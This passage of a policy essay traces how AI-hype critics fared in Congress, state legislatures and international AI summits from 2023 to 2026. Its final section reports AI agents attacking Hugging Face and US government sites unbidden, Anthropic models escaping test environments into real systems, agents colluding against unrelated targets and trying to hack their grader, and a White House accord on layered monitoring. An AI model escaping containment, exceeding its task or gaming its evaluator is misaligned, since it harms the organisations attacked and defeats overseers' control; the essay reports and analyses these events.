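Schumer and his co-hosts questioned the guests that morning, and other senators were not allowed to speak, Axios (2023) reported. The meeting was closed to the press and public. The guest list and the secrecy caused a backlash before the meeting began, according to Fortune (2023), and Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, both condemned the format. In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, Schumer (2023) told a later forum that "balanced, diverse, and wide-ranging views" had been a top priority.

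The balance of guests varied with the subject. The table sorts the guests at three forums by main affiliation. The names for the two December forums come from Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023), the fullest public record of the series.

| Affiliation | First forum, AI in general | Eighth forum, "doomsday scenarios" | Ninth forum, national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, investors and trade associations | 12 | 7 | 11 |
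| Former heads of technology companies | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Unions | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Universities, think tanks and advocacy groups | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Others | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 22 | 17 | 21 |

Unions supplied 13 of the 127 guests at the first seven forums, by Miller's count. Bender found 55 people labelled "tech industry" in the tracker's table of all nine forums, about a third of roughly 165 places. Investors, defence firms and consultancies had separate labels, so business as a whole had a larger share.

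Nobody appears to have published a similar count for formal AI hearings, where the majority party chooses most of the witnesses. Testimony at these hearings was sometimes closer to the critics' agenda than the forums' guest lists would suggest. Eight more hearings and three Senate briefings followed within months of Altman's first testimony in May 2023. Witnesses there routinely urged lawmakers to regulate the riskiest uses of AI, such as diagnosing patients or reviewing asylum applications, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation*.

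Only one of the nine forums was mainly about extreme risks. Schumer opened it by giving each guest 30 seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)", the probabilities that highly capable AI would end in disaster or turn out well. In their podcast episode *Congressional 'AI' Hearings Say More about Lawmakers*, Bender and Hanna (2023) treated this as proof that doomsayers had the Senate's attention. Bender compared it to a "sophomore dorm room conversation" and wanted senators to focus on privacy, labour rights and making companies test what they sell.

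Her irritation is easy to understand, since a number produced in 30 seconds doesn't help anyone draft a bill. But the answers don't fit the suspicion that companies talk up extinction for their own benefit. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who worries about losing control of AI, told Miller that several guests put p(doom) at zero, and that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest. This is one guest's account of a meeting with no transcript, but it suggests that the companies and investors in the room were at least as keen to play the risk down as to talk it up.

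Some of the people the critics most wanted lawmakers to meet were not invited. Ed Stackhouse, who had rated results for Google for ten years, drove from North Carolina to Washington on the day of the first forum, which Pichai, Google's chief executive, attended. Stackhouse was checking the answers of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, for $14.50 an hour. In *Statement from Ed Stackhouse*, a press release from his union, Stackhouse (2023) advised lawmakers to trust Google's workers on AI regulation instead of Google.

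### What Bender asked Congress to do

Bender's own invitations came from the House. In July 2023 she and her former student Mitchell spoke to a group of House Democrats about the risks of AI, according to Mitchell's remarks, published by Hugging Face (2023). On 28 September Bender gave opening remarks at a roundtable on AI in the workplace held by Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House education and workforce committee. She used part of them to object to the term "AI".

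According to the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Scott Hosted a Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2023), Scott opened the event by warning that AI could put people out of work, invade their privacy, make it harder to organise a union and disadvantage women, older people and people with disabilities. But his party was in the minority, and a roundtable has no power to produce a bill.

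Three weeks later, on 18 October, Bender testified to a more useful audience, two subcommittees of the House science committee chaired by the Republicans Jay Obernolte and Mike Collins. The committee's background paper for the hearing said that ChatGPT's training enabled it to "understand" language, a claim she had disputed for three years.

Bender (2023), in *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender*, made five requests. She wanted people to know when they were dealing with synthetic text or an automated decision. She asked that developers be required to disclose their training data and how well their systems performed, citing the papers on datasheets, model cards and data statements. She wanted an identifiable person or organisation to be accountable for every output, and people harmed by an automated system to have a way to challenge it. She also asked the government to fund research in the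 humanities and social sciences on what technology does to society.

She also called talk of existential risk "a deflection and a distraction", and said that ChatGPT's only task was to produce a likely next word. The second claim looks much weaker now than it did then. Her five requests don't depend on either claim, so a legislator who fears rogue AI could vote for all of them. Her proposals were weakest on labour. She listed exploited data workers and skilled jobs turned into gig work among the harms, but none of her remedies dealt directly with pay, dismissal or bargaining.

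Civil society groups continued to get invitations after 2023. In January 2026, for example, Alexandra Reeve Givens testified for the Center for Democracy & Technology before the education and workforce committee about AI and workers' rights (Givens, 2026).

### Advisers paid by donors and companies

A witness usually gets five minutes to speak, while a congressional aide helps choose the witnesses, writes the questions and drafts the bill. Members' offices have few people who understand AI, so they welcome fellows paid by outside funders.

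In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and is a leading funder of work on existential risk. *Politico* quoted critics who thought the network was steering Congress's attention towards far-off catastrophes and its policy towards licensing rules that would suit the largest AI companies. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 added to the suspicion. Open Philanthropy and Horizon denied directing the fellows' work.

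*Politico*'s reporting on the fellows is better evidence for the distraction argument than anything in the pause letter, because it concerns staff, whose time is limited. But *Politico* showed where the fellows worked, not what effect they had. To find that out, somebody would have to compare similar offices with and without fellows, looking at which bills each office wrote and whom it invited to testify.

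More than one camp has funded congressional fellows. That December *Politico* reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for a separate group of AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The Ford Foundation, one of DAIR's funders, has supported TechCongress, which also places technologists in congressional offices. Congress could get advice that no donor had paid for by hiring its own experts, as it did until it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

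### The Senate's roadmap and the shadow report

Schumer's group published its conclusions in May 2024 as a "roadmap" for the Senate. Swipe Insight's *US Senate AI Group Releases Roadmap for AI Policy* (2024) lists protection of privacy and intellectual property, support for innovation, and the armed forces' access to AI among the roadmap's themes. The senators recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. On discrimination, they said that existing law applied to AI and asked committees to look for gaps. They named one practice they wanted to ban, the kind of "social scoring" associated with China.

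AI Now and other civil society groups answered the senators within days with a shadow report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. They wanted binding rules on privacy, discrimination, workplace surveillance, market power and the environmental cost of data centres, and objected that the senators had offered the industry public money while asking little in return.

| Question | Senate roadmap | Shadow report |
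|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Keep the American lead in AI and manage its risks | Protect the public from harm and from the power of large companies |
| Most specific proposal | $32 billion a year for research | Enforceable duties on companies |
| Discrimination | Apply existing law and look for gaps | Pass new civil rights protections |
| Who acts next | Senate committees, if they choose | Congress, by passing laws |

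The shadow report was right about the roadmap's weakness. Schumer had said that hearings were too slow, but he spent most of a year on private meetings and then handed the subject back to the committees that hold hearings. But the roadmap did no more for people worried about extinction. It only asked committees to consider that issue too, so everyone who wanted binding rules lost.

The clearest exception was the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The House passed it 409 to 2. Bender and Hanna had written about this harm, but the people who persuaded Congress were teenage victims, such as Elliston Berry of Texas, and their parents, who were not part of the AI debate.

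### Catastrophic risk and data centres in 2026

The main federal threat to the critics' agenda was pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. On 21 May 2025 a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation. The R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation* reports that R Street itself, the US Chamber of Commerce and an investor testified on the industry side. The Democrats' only witness, Amba Kak of AI Now, defended state laws. The next day the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1.

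Obernolte, who had chaired Bender's hearing, returned to the idea in June 2026 with a Democrat, Lori Trahan. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would apply mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that these companies would have to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Fines could reach $1 million a day. In exchange, the federal government would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

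A wrongful arrest would fall far short of that definition, and so would a hiring tool that unfairly rejected a million applicants. But the draft would leave states free to regulate how people use AI, which is where most present harms occur. The critics' direct loss would be limited to disclosure rules. Trahan's office said the draft would override California's law on summaries of training data and part of its law on marking AI-generated content. Obernolte had heard Bender ask for both kinds of disclosure in 2023.

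Groups worried about advanced AI also criticized the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation called pre-emption a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought its protections were too weak to justify overriding the states. These groups and the critics of AI hype defended the same state powers for different reasons.

The draft had not become law by early December 2026. AI safety bills also stalled in the Senate, where Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two of them in September, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The White House settled for a voluntary accord with AI companies that month. Because Congress would not legislate on catastrophic risks either, it is hard to argue that concern about them crowded out laws on present harms.

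Congress did act on power supplies. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) expected nothing before the midterm elections except possibly a "relatively toothless" measure on AI's effect on electricity bills. After the elections, Congress quickly passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Heinrich, one of the forum hosts, had introduced with another Democrat and two Republicans. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, with Schumer in favour and Rounds against, and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. Trump signed it two days later, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). Geman (2026) reported in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* that the bill deeply divided Democrats.

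The Act speeds up permits for power lines, pipelines, solar farms and other energy projects, narrows environmental reviews and limits lawsuits. Little of it mentions data centres, but in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, Blum (2026) calls it "very much a data center bill", because a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to building them. The Act also directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. In *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, Edwards (2026) reports an estimate, relayed by Heinrich's office, that they could pay about $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, about $35 billion more than under existing policy.

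The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), published before the Senate vote, called the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry. It said the bill would take away the few powers that local, state and tribal authorities had over technology companies, and dismissed the bill's protections for electricity customers as token.

The Act speeds up permits and has data centres pay more, so "bailout" is the wrong word for it. Wind and solar developers supported it too, since they need new power lines to reach cities. AI Now's complaint about residents' loss of power is stronger, because people who want to stop a gas-fired plant next to a data centre now have a shorter review in which to object and fewer chances to sue. The $55 billion figure is a consultancy's forecast quoted by the bill's own sponsor, so whether the payments are token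 will depend on the rules regulators write.

Bender and Hanna also opposed the bill. The notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, say that voters had rejected data centres and that leading Democrats had responded by moving closer to the technology industry and to "AI safety" grifters. However, most House Democrats voted against the bill, though 46 supported it. Critics and environmental groups lost to an unusual alliance of industry, unions and clean-energy companies, and concerns about human extinction had very little to do with the vote.

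### What states, unions and residents won

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed dozens of technology bills in September 2026. Lau and colleagues report that seven regulate data centres' use of energy and water. SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a plan for users in crisis, offer parental controls and undergo outside child safety audits. Its name recalls Adam Raine, whose parents had sued OpenAI over his death. SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, forbids employers to let AI alone decide whom to discipline or dismiss. Two more laws set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors, which is close to what Raji has long recommended.

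Together with earlier Californian laws, these come closer to Bender's 2023 requests than anything Congress has passed.

| Bender's request | Closest law by December 2026 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people about synthetic media and automated decisions | SB 942 makes large providers mark AI-generated images, video and audio | Text, her main concern |
| Disclose training data and performance | AB 2013 makes developers publish summaries of training data | Performance |
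| Make somebody accountable for outputs | AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own | Harms for which no other law allows a claim |
| Give people recourse | SB 947 keeps a human in decisions on discipline and dismissal | Most decisions outside work |
| Fund research on technology and society | None | Everything |

Legislators may not have taken any of this from her. Unions had backed an earlier version of the No Robo Bosses Act, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, and they tried again the next year. A grieving family and its lawyers drew attention to chatbots. Residents who fight data centres complain mostly about electricity bills, water and noise, according to Edwards, and they would do so even if nobody had written the Stochastic Parrots paper. These campaigns advanced the critics' concerns, but there is little evidence here that the critics themselves had influence.

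Unions sometimes won protections without legislation. Meredith Stiehm, president of the Writers Guild of America West, attended the first Insight Forum while her members were on strike. The strike ended two weeks later with a contract under which studios can't require writers to use AI and must tell them when material they are given is AI-generated. The contract covered about 11,500 film and television writers and met Bender's first request before she had testified. Actors later won substantial control over digital copies of themselves. These contracts protect only union members, so a freelance illustrator without a union has no similar protection.

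Local campaigns can win a council vote and still fail to stop a project. In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing land for a huge data centre that residents feared would strain the desert city's water and power. The developer carried on with the project outside the city limits. State laws on energy and water use are harder to avoid by moving a project, which is one reason California's seven such laws matter.

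States have disappointed the critics too. Newsom vetoed several other bills that unions wanted, including one to restrict replacing mental health workers with AI, although Illinois had banned AI therapy a year earlier. Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by high-risk AI in 2024 and then postponed it, much as the EU did with its own rules. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the catastrophic risks of the most advanced models, so their legislatures seem able to deal with these risks as well as present harms.

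Judging by this record, helping unions and state legislators draft bills has probably done more for the critics' cause, hour for hour, than testifying in Washington. But the critics can't ignore Congress, because it can override the states. The proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws would have made most of California's new protections useless. Governors and attorneys general from both parties fought it in 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a conservative Republican, led the effort to remove it because she wanted to save her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices.

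## Who was invited to the international AI summits and expert panels

Critics of AI hype have found it easier to get into international meetings on AI than to change what governments agree there. A few of them attended the first AI summit, a small meeting about extreme risks held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Later hosts broadened the agenda, but most of the promises became vaguer. Critics have had a more direct part in expert reports, which some of them helped write.

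### Bletchley Park and the "missed opportunity"

The British government limited the AI Safety Summit to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available, and to a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) names two risks as the focus: misuse, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems.

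The government's guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 46 organisations from "academia and civil society" (38% of the list, the largest share), 40 from industry, 27 foreign governments and seven international bodies. But the government defined "academia and civil society" broadly, including a British government research funder, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, and the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies founded. The category also included at least five groups that work mainly on catastrophic risk, such as the Future of Life Institute. AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League were on the list, but DAIR and the trade unions were not.

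Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They called the event "a missed opportunity" because it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, quotes their examples, which include people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), whose member unions represent 5.5 million British workers, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Amnesty International and the main American union federation also signed, as did AI Now and Mozilla, although those last two had places at the summit.

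The government argued that AI's other harms, including bias, misinformation and mass automation, were best left to forums already working on them, such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7, and to each country's policies. Sunak said people need not lose sleep over existential risk yet, but that its consequences would be "incredibly serious", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*.

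Matt Clifford, who helped to organise the summit, said the venue was small and a focused discussion needed about 100 people. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that he wanted companies there only if they were building the most powerful models, so that others could scrutinise them. Officials also said they had heard from a wider range of people at 24 events before the summit.

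The argument about other forums was partly right. In May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Britain signed it that September. None of the summits has produced anything binding. However, the treaty lets each government choose how to apply it to private companies, and Sunak had said shortly before the summit that Britain would not rush to regulate. Someone fired by an algorithm could therefore expect little help from either process in the near future.

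The organisers invited Darktrace, a cybersecurity firm, and techUK, a trade association, although neither was building the most powerful models, so the need for a small meeting does not explain who was invited. The TUC could have had one seat without making the discussion less focused.

### What the critics inside could change

On the second day, Amba Kak of AI Now was one of three civil society representatives who met with government leaders and company executives. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak* (Kak, 2023), she warned them that a handful of companies might further entrench their power over the economy. Ten countries, the EU and nine companies backed a plan there for governments to help test new models before release. Kak, a leading critic, agreed with the companies on this point and praised the testing.

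Twelve guests, including Raji, AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League, signed the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), which the Center for Democracy & Technology published. The signatories asked governments to enforce existing laws first, then require independent testing and give injured people a way to seek redress. They also warned that a dozen guests could not speak for everyone AI affects. One signatory, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, works on extreme risks and evidently saw no conflict between that work and the critics' demands.

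About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The summary records that participants wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* credits the few critics who attended with this passage. That is plausible, but a chair's summary is not binding. The 28 countries and the EU had published their agreed text, *The Bletchley Declaration* (2023), on the first day, so the guests had little chance to influence it. The declaration lists fairness and bias mitigation among the issues that need attention, then deals mainly with frontier models.

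### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The later summits covered more of the critics' subjects. The table compares the summits' agendas, civil society's share and the main wording of the final texts. The civil society figures are only roughly comparable because each host counted different things.

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Misuse and loss of control | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Public-interest AI, work, innovation, trust and governance | Access to AI, development and national control of technology |
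| Civil society | 46 of 120 listed bodies, including universities | 9 of 50 listed bodies, including universities | 10 of 52 members of the governance working group | Open to the public, no breakdown |
| Labour | Employment named as an area of risk | Retraining | A network to study effects on jobs | Development of "human capital" |
| Bias | "Bias mitigation" in a list of issues | Cultural, linguistic and gender diversity | Gender equality and linguistic diversity | Trustworthy AI |
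| Environment | Only as a problem AI might help solve | Developers encouraged to consider energy and resource use | Sustainable AI as a priority | Energy efficiency as one of seven themes |

In Seoul the share of academia and civil society fell to 18%, judging by the guest list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The list omits eight governments whose ministers endorsed the final statement, and adding them lowers the share to about 16%. AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League were no longer on the list, though it included Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that Rumman Chowdhury co-founded. The categories were also inconsistent between summits. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, was listed under academia and civil society at Bletchley but among the companies in Seoul.

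Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Computer Weekly for its article *AI Seoul Summit review* that organisers had not necessarily fixed the lack of unions and civil society groups. In the same article, Cantwell-Corn welcomed the broader discussion of risk. He thought a new British research fund could support work on employment, public services and the market power of large companies. Critics of AI hype therefore had fewer places in Seoul than at Bletchley, but heard more discussion of the subjects they work on.

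France's summit in Paris drew more than 1,000 participants. A working group on governance met for seven months to help prepare for it, and its chairs, Singh and Verdier, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that ten of its 52 members were civil society organisations. But in *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance*, Sarkar (2026) records complaints that France invited very few academic and civil society organisations to the main event, and fewer still from the "Global Majority", the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America where most people live. Critics of AI's effects on work also held a "counter-summit" in Paris.

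India was the first Global Majority country to host one of the summits, and it opened the event to the public. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports 600,000 participants, but the total does not separate campaigners from students or salespeople. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Impact Summit Promises Little More Than Spectacle* analysed 793 public events and found that the government and large technology companies had most of the power to set the agenda.

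*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisers did not admit the civil society participants among those 600,000 on the day that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, spoke to heads of state and company executives. The sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had served in the Biden White House, criticised this on a panel that the organisers had put in a distant room for the last session of the last day.

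### Did the broader agenda bring firmer commitments?

The most specific promises came from the narrower summits. Bletchley produced the plan for testing models before release, and Britain launched its AI Safety Institute there. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to set limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. An outsider can check whether a company has published its limits much more easily than whether a government has promoted gender diversity or encouraged developers to think about their energy use.

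Access Now's *AI Action Summit* praised the intentions of the Paris statement but called it "devoid of tangible action". Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the statement, but Britain refused, partly because it lacked "practical clarity on global governance", according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The United States refused for different reasons, having just elected a government hostile to AI regulation. More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, later signed the New Delhi declaration. According to Hickok and colleagues, it neglects human rights and sets up no way to track whether signatories keep their voluntary commitments. The declaration's charter on access to AI is "voluntary and non-binding".

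But the broader agenda was probably not the main cause of the vagueness. The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, and each additional government could object to firm wording. The American election would have made agreement difficult on almost any agenda. Companies had also found the safety promises easy to make. Seven, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published safety policies days before Bletchley. A pledge to publish the electricity and water use of every data centre would have been just as specific as one to test models, but the companies would have found it harder to make.

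The narrow agenda also led governments to make promises they did not keep. In the Seoul statements (2024), ministers said they hoped to propose thresholds for severe risk in time for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none. Britain said at Bletchley that its new institute would explore all AI risks, including bias and misinformation. Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias.

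The later summits did produce some specific results. France launched Current AI, a fund for public-interest projects, with an initial $400 million. In New Delhi, leading AI companies volunteered to improve their tests in more languages and to share summary data on how people use their products, which could help governments study the effect on jobs. These results came from smaller groups that had agreed on a single project, not from the declarations.

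One possible response is to make the meetings smaller again. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) considers an informal group of the most advanced AI nations, which would decide whom else to admit. Such a group could probably agree on testing more easily, but it would deserve the old complaint that a few rich countries decide for everyone else. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) already finds that countries such as Britain and the United States tend to dominate the discussion.

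### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it, and participating countries named representatives to an advisory panel. Bengio and the writers decided what the report would contain.

Several critics took part in the first full edition, published in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. The writers included Raji, Emma Strubell, whose energy estimates the Stochastic Parrots paper had used, and Chinasa Okolo, who had signed the communique at Bletchley. They also included Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI, with Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan and Nelson were senior advisers. The edition had separate sections on bias, environmental damage, privacy, copyright and the dominance of a few companies, as well as sections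 on weapons and loss of control.

The second edition, published in February 2026, concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's abilities. It has eight sections on risk:

- criminal uses of AI-generated content
- influence and manipulation
- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- unreliable systems
- loss of control
- effects on the labour market
- threats to human autonomy

The 2026 edition still covers some present harms in detail. The section on criminal content discusses fake sexual images, which mostly target women and girls. The section on labour reports little evidence of an effect on overall employment so far, but some evidence of falling demand for junior workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as writing. Bias, privacy, copyright and the environment no longer have their own sections, and the edition covers biased hiring software in less detail than biological weapons.

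The justification for narrowing the report, as for narrowing the Bletchley summit, is that other bodies can cover the rest. This is reasonable for a report that has to keep up with fast-moving research, provided governments also read the other bodies' work.

### The UN's advisory body and scientific panel

In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed 39 people to an advisory body on AI after receiving more than 1,800 nominations. They served as individuals and did not represent their countries or employers. One was Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist who examines the data used to train AI. In 2020 she and a colleague found racist and sexist labels in a collection of 80 million images, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew it.

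Birhane served alongside Nelson, Mira Murati of OpenAI, co-chair James Manyika of Google, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. In their final report, in September 2024, members suggested grouping risks by who or what is vulnerable, such as individuals, societies, economies and the environment. This is closer to the critics' approach than a scale based on how powerful a model is. Birhane may have influenced the suggestion, but a joint report by 39 people does not show who contributed which idea.

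Members also recommended an international scientific panel, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. More than 2,600 people applied for its 40 places. Guterres chose the candidates, and the assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel's members include Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner and fierce critic of technology companies. The panel summarises evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but must not prescribe policy.

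No country may have more than two members on the UN panel. The two Americans are Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist, and Martha Palmer, a computational linguist like Bender. With only two places for Americans, the fact that a particular American critic was not chosen is not evidence that the UN wanted to exclude her.

### Why critics were missing from the decisions

The unions at Bletchley are the clearest case of people who were not invited. Kate Bell of the TUC said before the summit that unions and wider civil society "have been denied proper representation". DAIR's absence is harder to interpret, because the guest list does not show who declined an invitation. Others may have been willing but unable to come. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) notes that guests from outside government learned of their places a month or less in advance, while British visas took three weeks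 on average. The New Delhi summit coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox", in which civil society speaks on more and more panels but still has no part in setting the agenda or making decisions. In July 2025, less than two years after the UN chose her as an adviser, Birhane gave a keynote at AI for Good, a summit in Geneva run by the UN's telecommunications agency. Almost half of the speakers came from technology companies. She said that shortly before her talk the organisers made her remove material, including references to Palestine. Alanoca and Okolo describe this as censorship.

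No leading critic seems to have publicly refused an invitation to any of the four main summits. AI Now came close before New Delhi, asking in *Reframing Impact*, "Should we even engage?" It thought campaigns against AI companies were strongest at national and local level, and that summits might distract from them. The record of American states and unions supports that view. Access Now is a clearer example of withdrawal. It resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020 because it had seen no sign that membership changed how companies behaved. Three years later, Britain classed the Partnership as part of academia and civil society.

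Extra seats would have helped the TUC in 2023 but done little for Kak, who had a seat when most of the text was already settled. Switzerland, which will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, could publish a draft declaration several weeks in advance, invite comments and explain which ones it rejected. The series has no permanent secretariat, so the Swiss government would also have to decide who checks whether earlier promises have been kept.

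## The 2026 slowdown pledges and the dispute over motives

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower progress, after AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Gebru and other critics suspected that the warnings mainly served the companies. The companies did have something to gain, but that doesn't show whether the danger is real, and the break-ins have made the danger harder to dismiss as speculation.

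### From a resignation to an accord

In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, where Mitchell works, and OpenAI stopped developing models for a time. Anthropic also admitted that its models had escaped from test environments and reached real computer systems.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and he denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt". Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making models behave as intended, replied that Coxon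 was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) noted that Anthropic had also dropped an earlier pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks.

The day after Coxon's announcement, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which a Claude model had reached an outside organisation's systems during a test. Google, Meta and OpenAI disclosed their own incidents that summer and autumn.

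Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons. AI had begun to help build its successors, which could soon exceed people's ability to control them. In the Hugging Face attack, agents had also worked together against targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

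Amodei proposed three steps. First, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees, and he wanted governments to require its competitors to do the same. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not want to halt training altogether.

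The same day, Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay without promising anything similar, according to Lau and colleagues. Four chatbot subscribers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that a coordinated slowdown would break competition law.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. Hours later it paused training of its latest models, for the second time in three months. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Three days later it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

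President Trump had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. On 29 September he nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
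2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

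OpenAI launched a range of more independent AI products on the day of the accord, and *The New York Times* reported that the company's executives had dismissed staff warnings about safety months before the break-ins. OpenAI's restraint was also brief, and by late November researchers were using GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model the company had held back.

### The critics' response

Two days after the accord, Gebru gave an interview accusing company leaders of regulatory capture and of avoiding liability under existing law. According to the summary in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman 2026), they should have been discussing "faulty, unreliable systems".

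In November Gebru said she took the underlying message to be that AI will bring utopia if "we, the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had been "amping up this rhetoric" because they wanted defence contracts and planned to sell shares to the public. She said they were now using the rhetoric as an excuse not to sell the shares.

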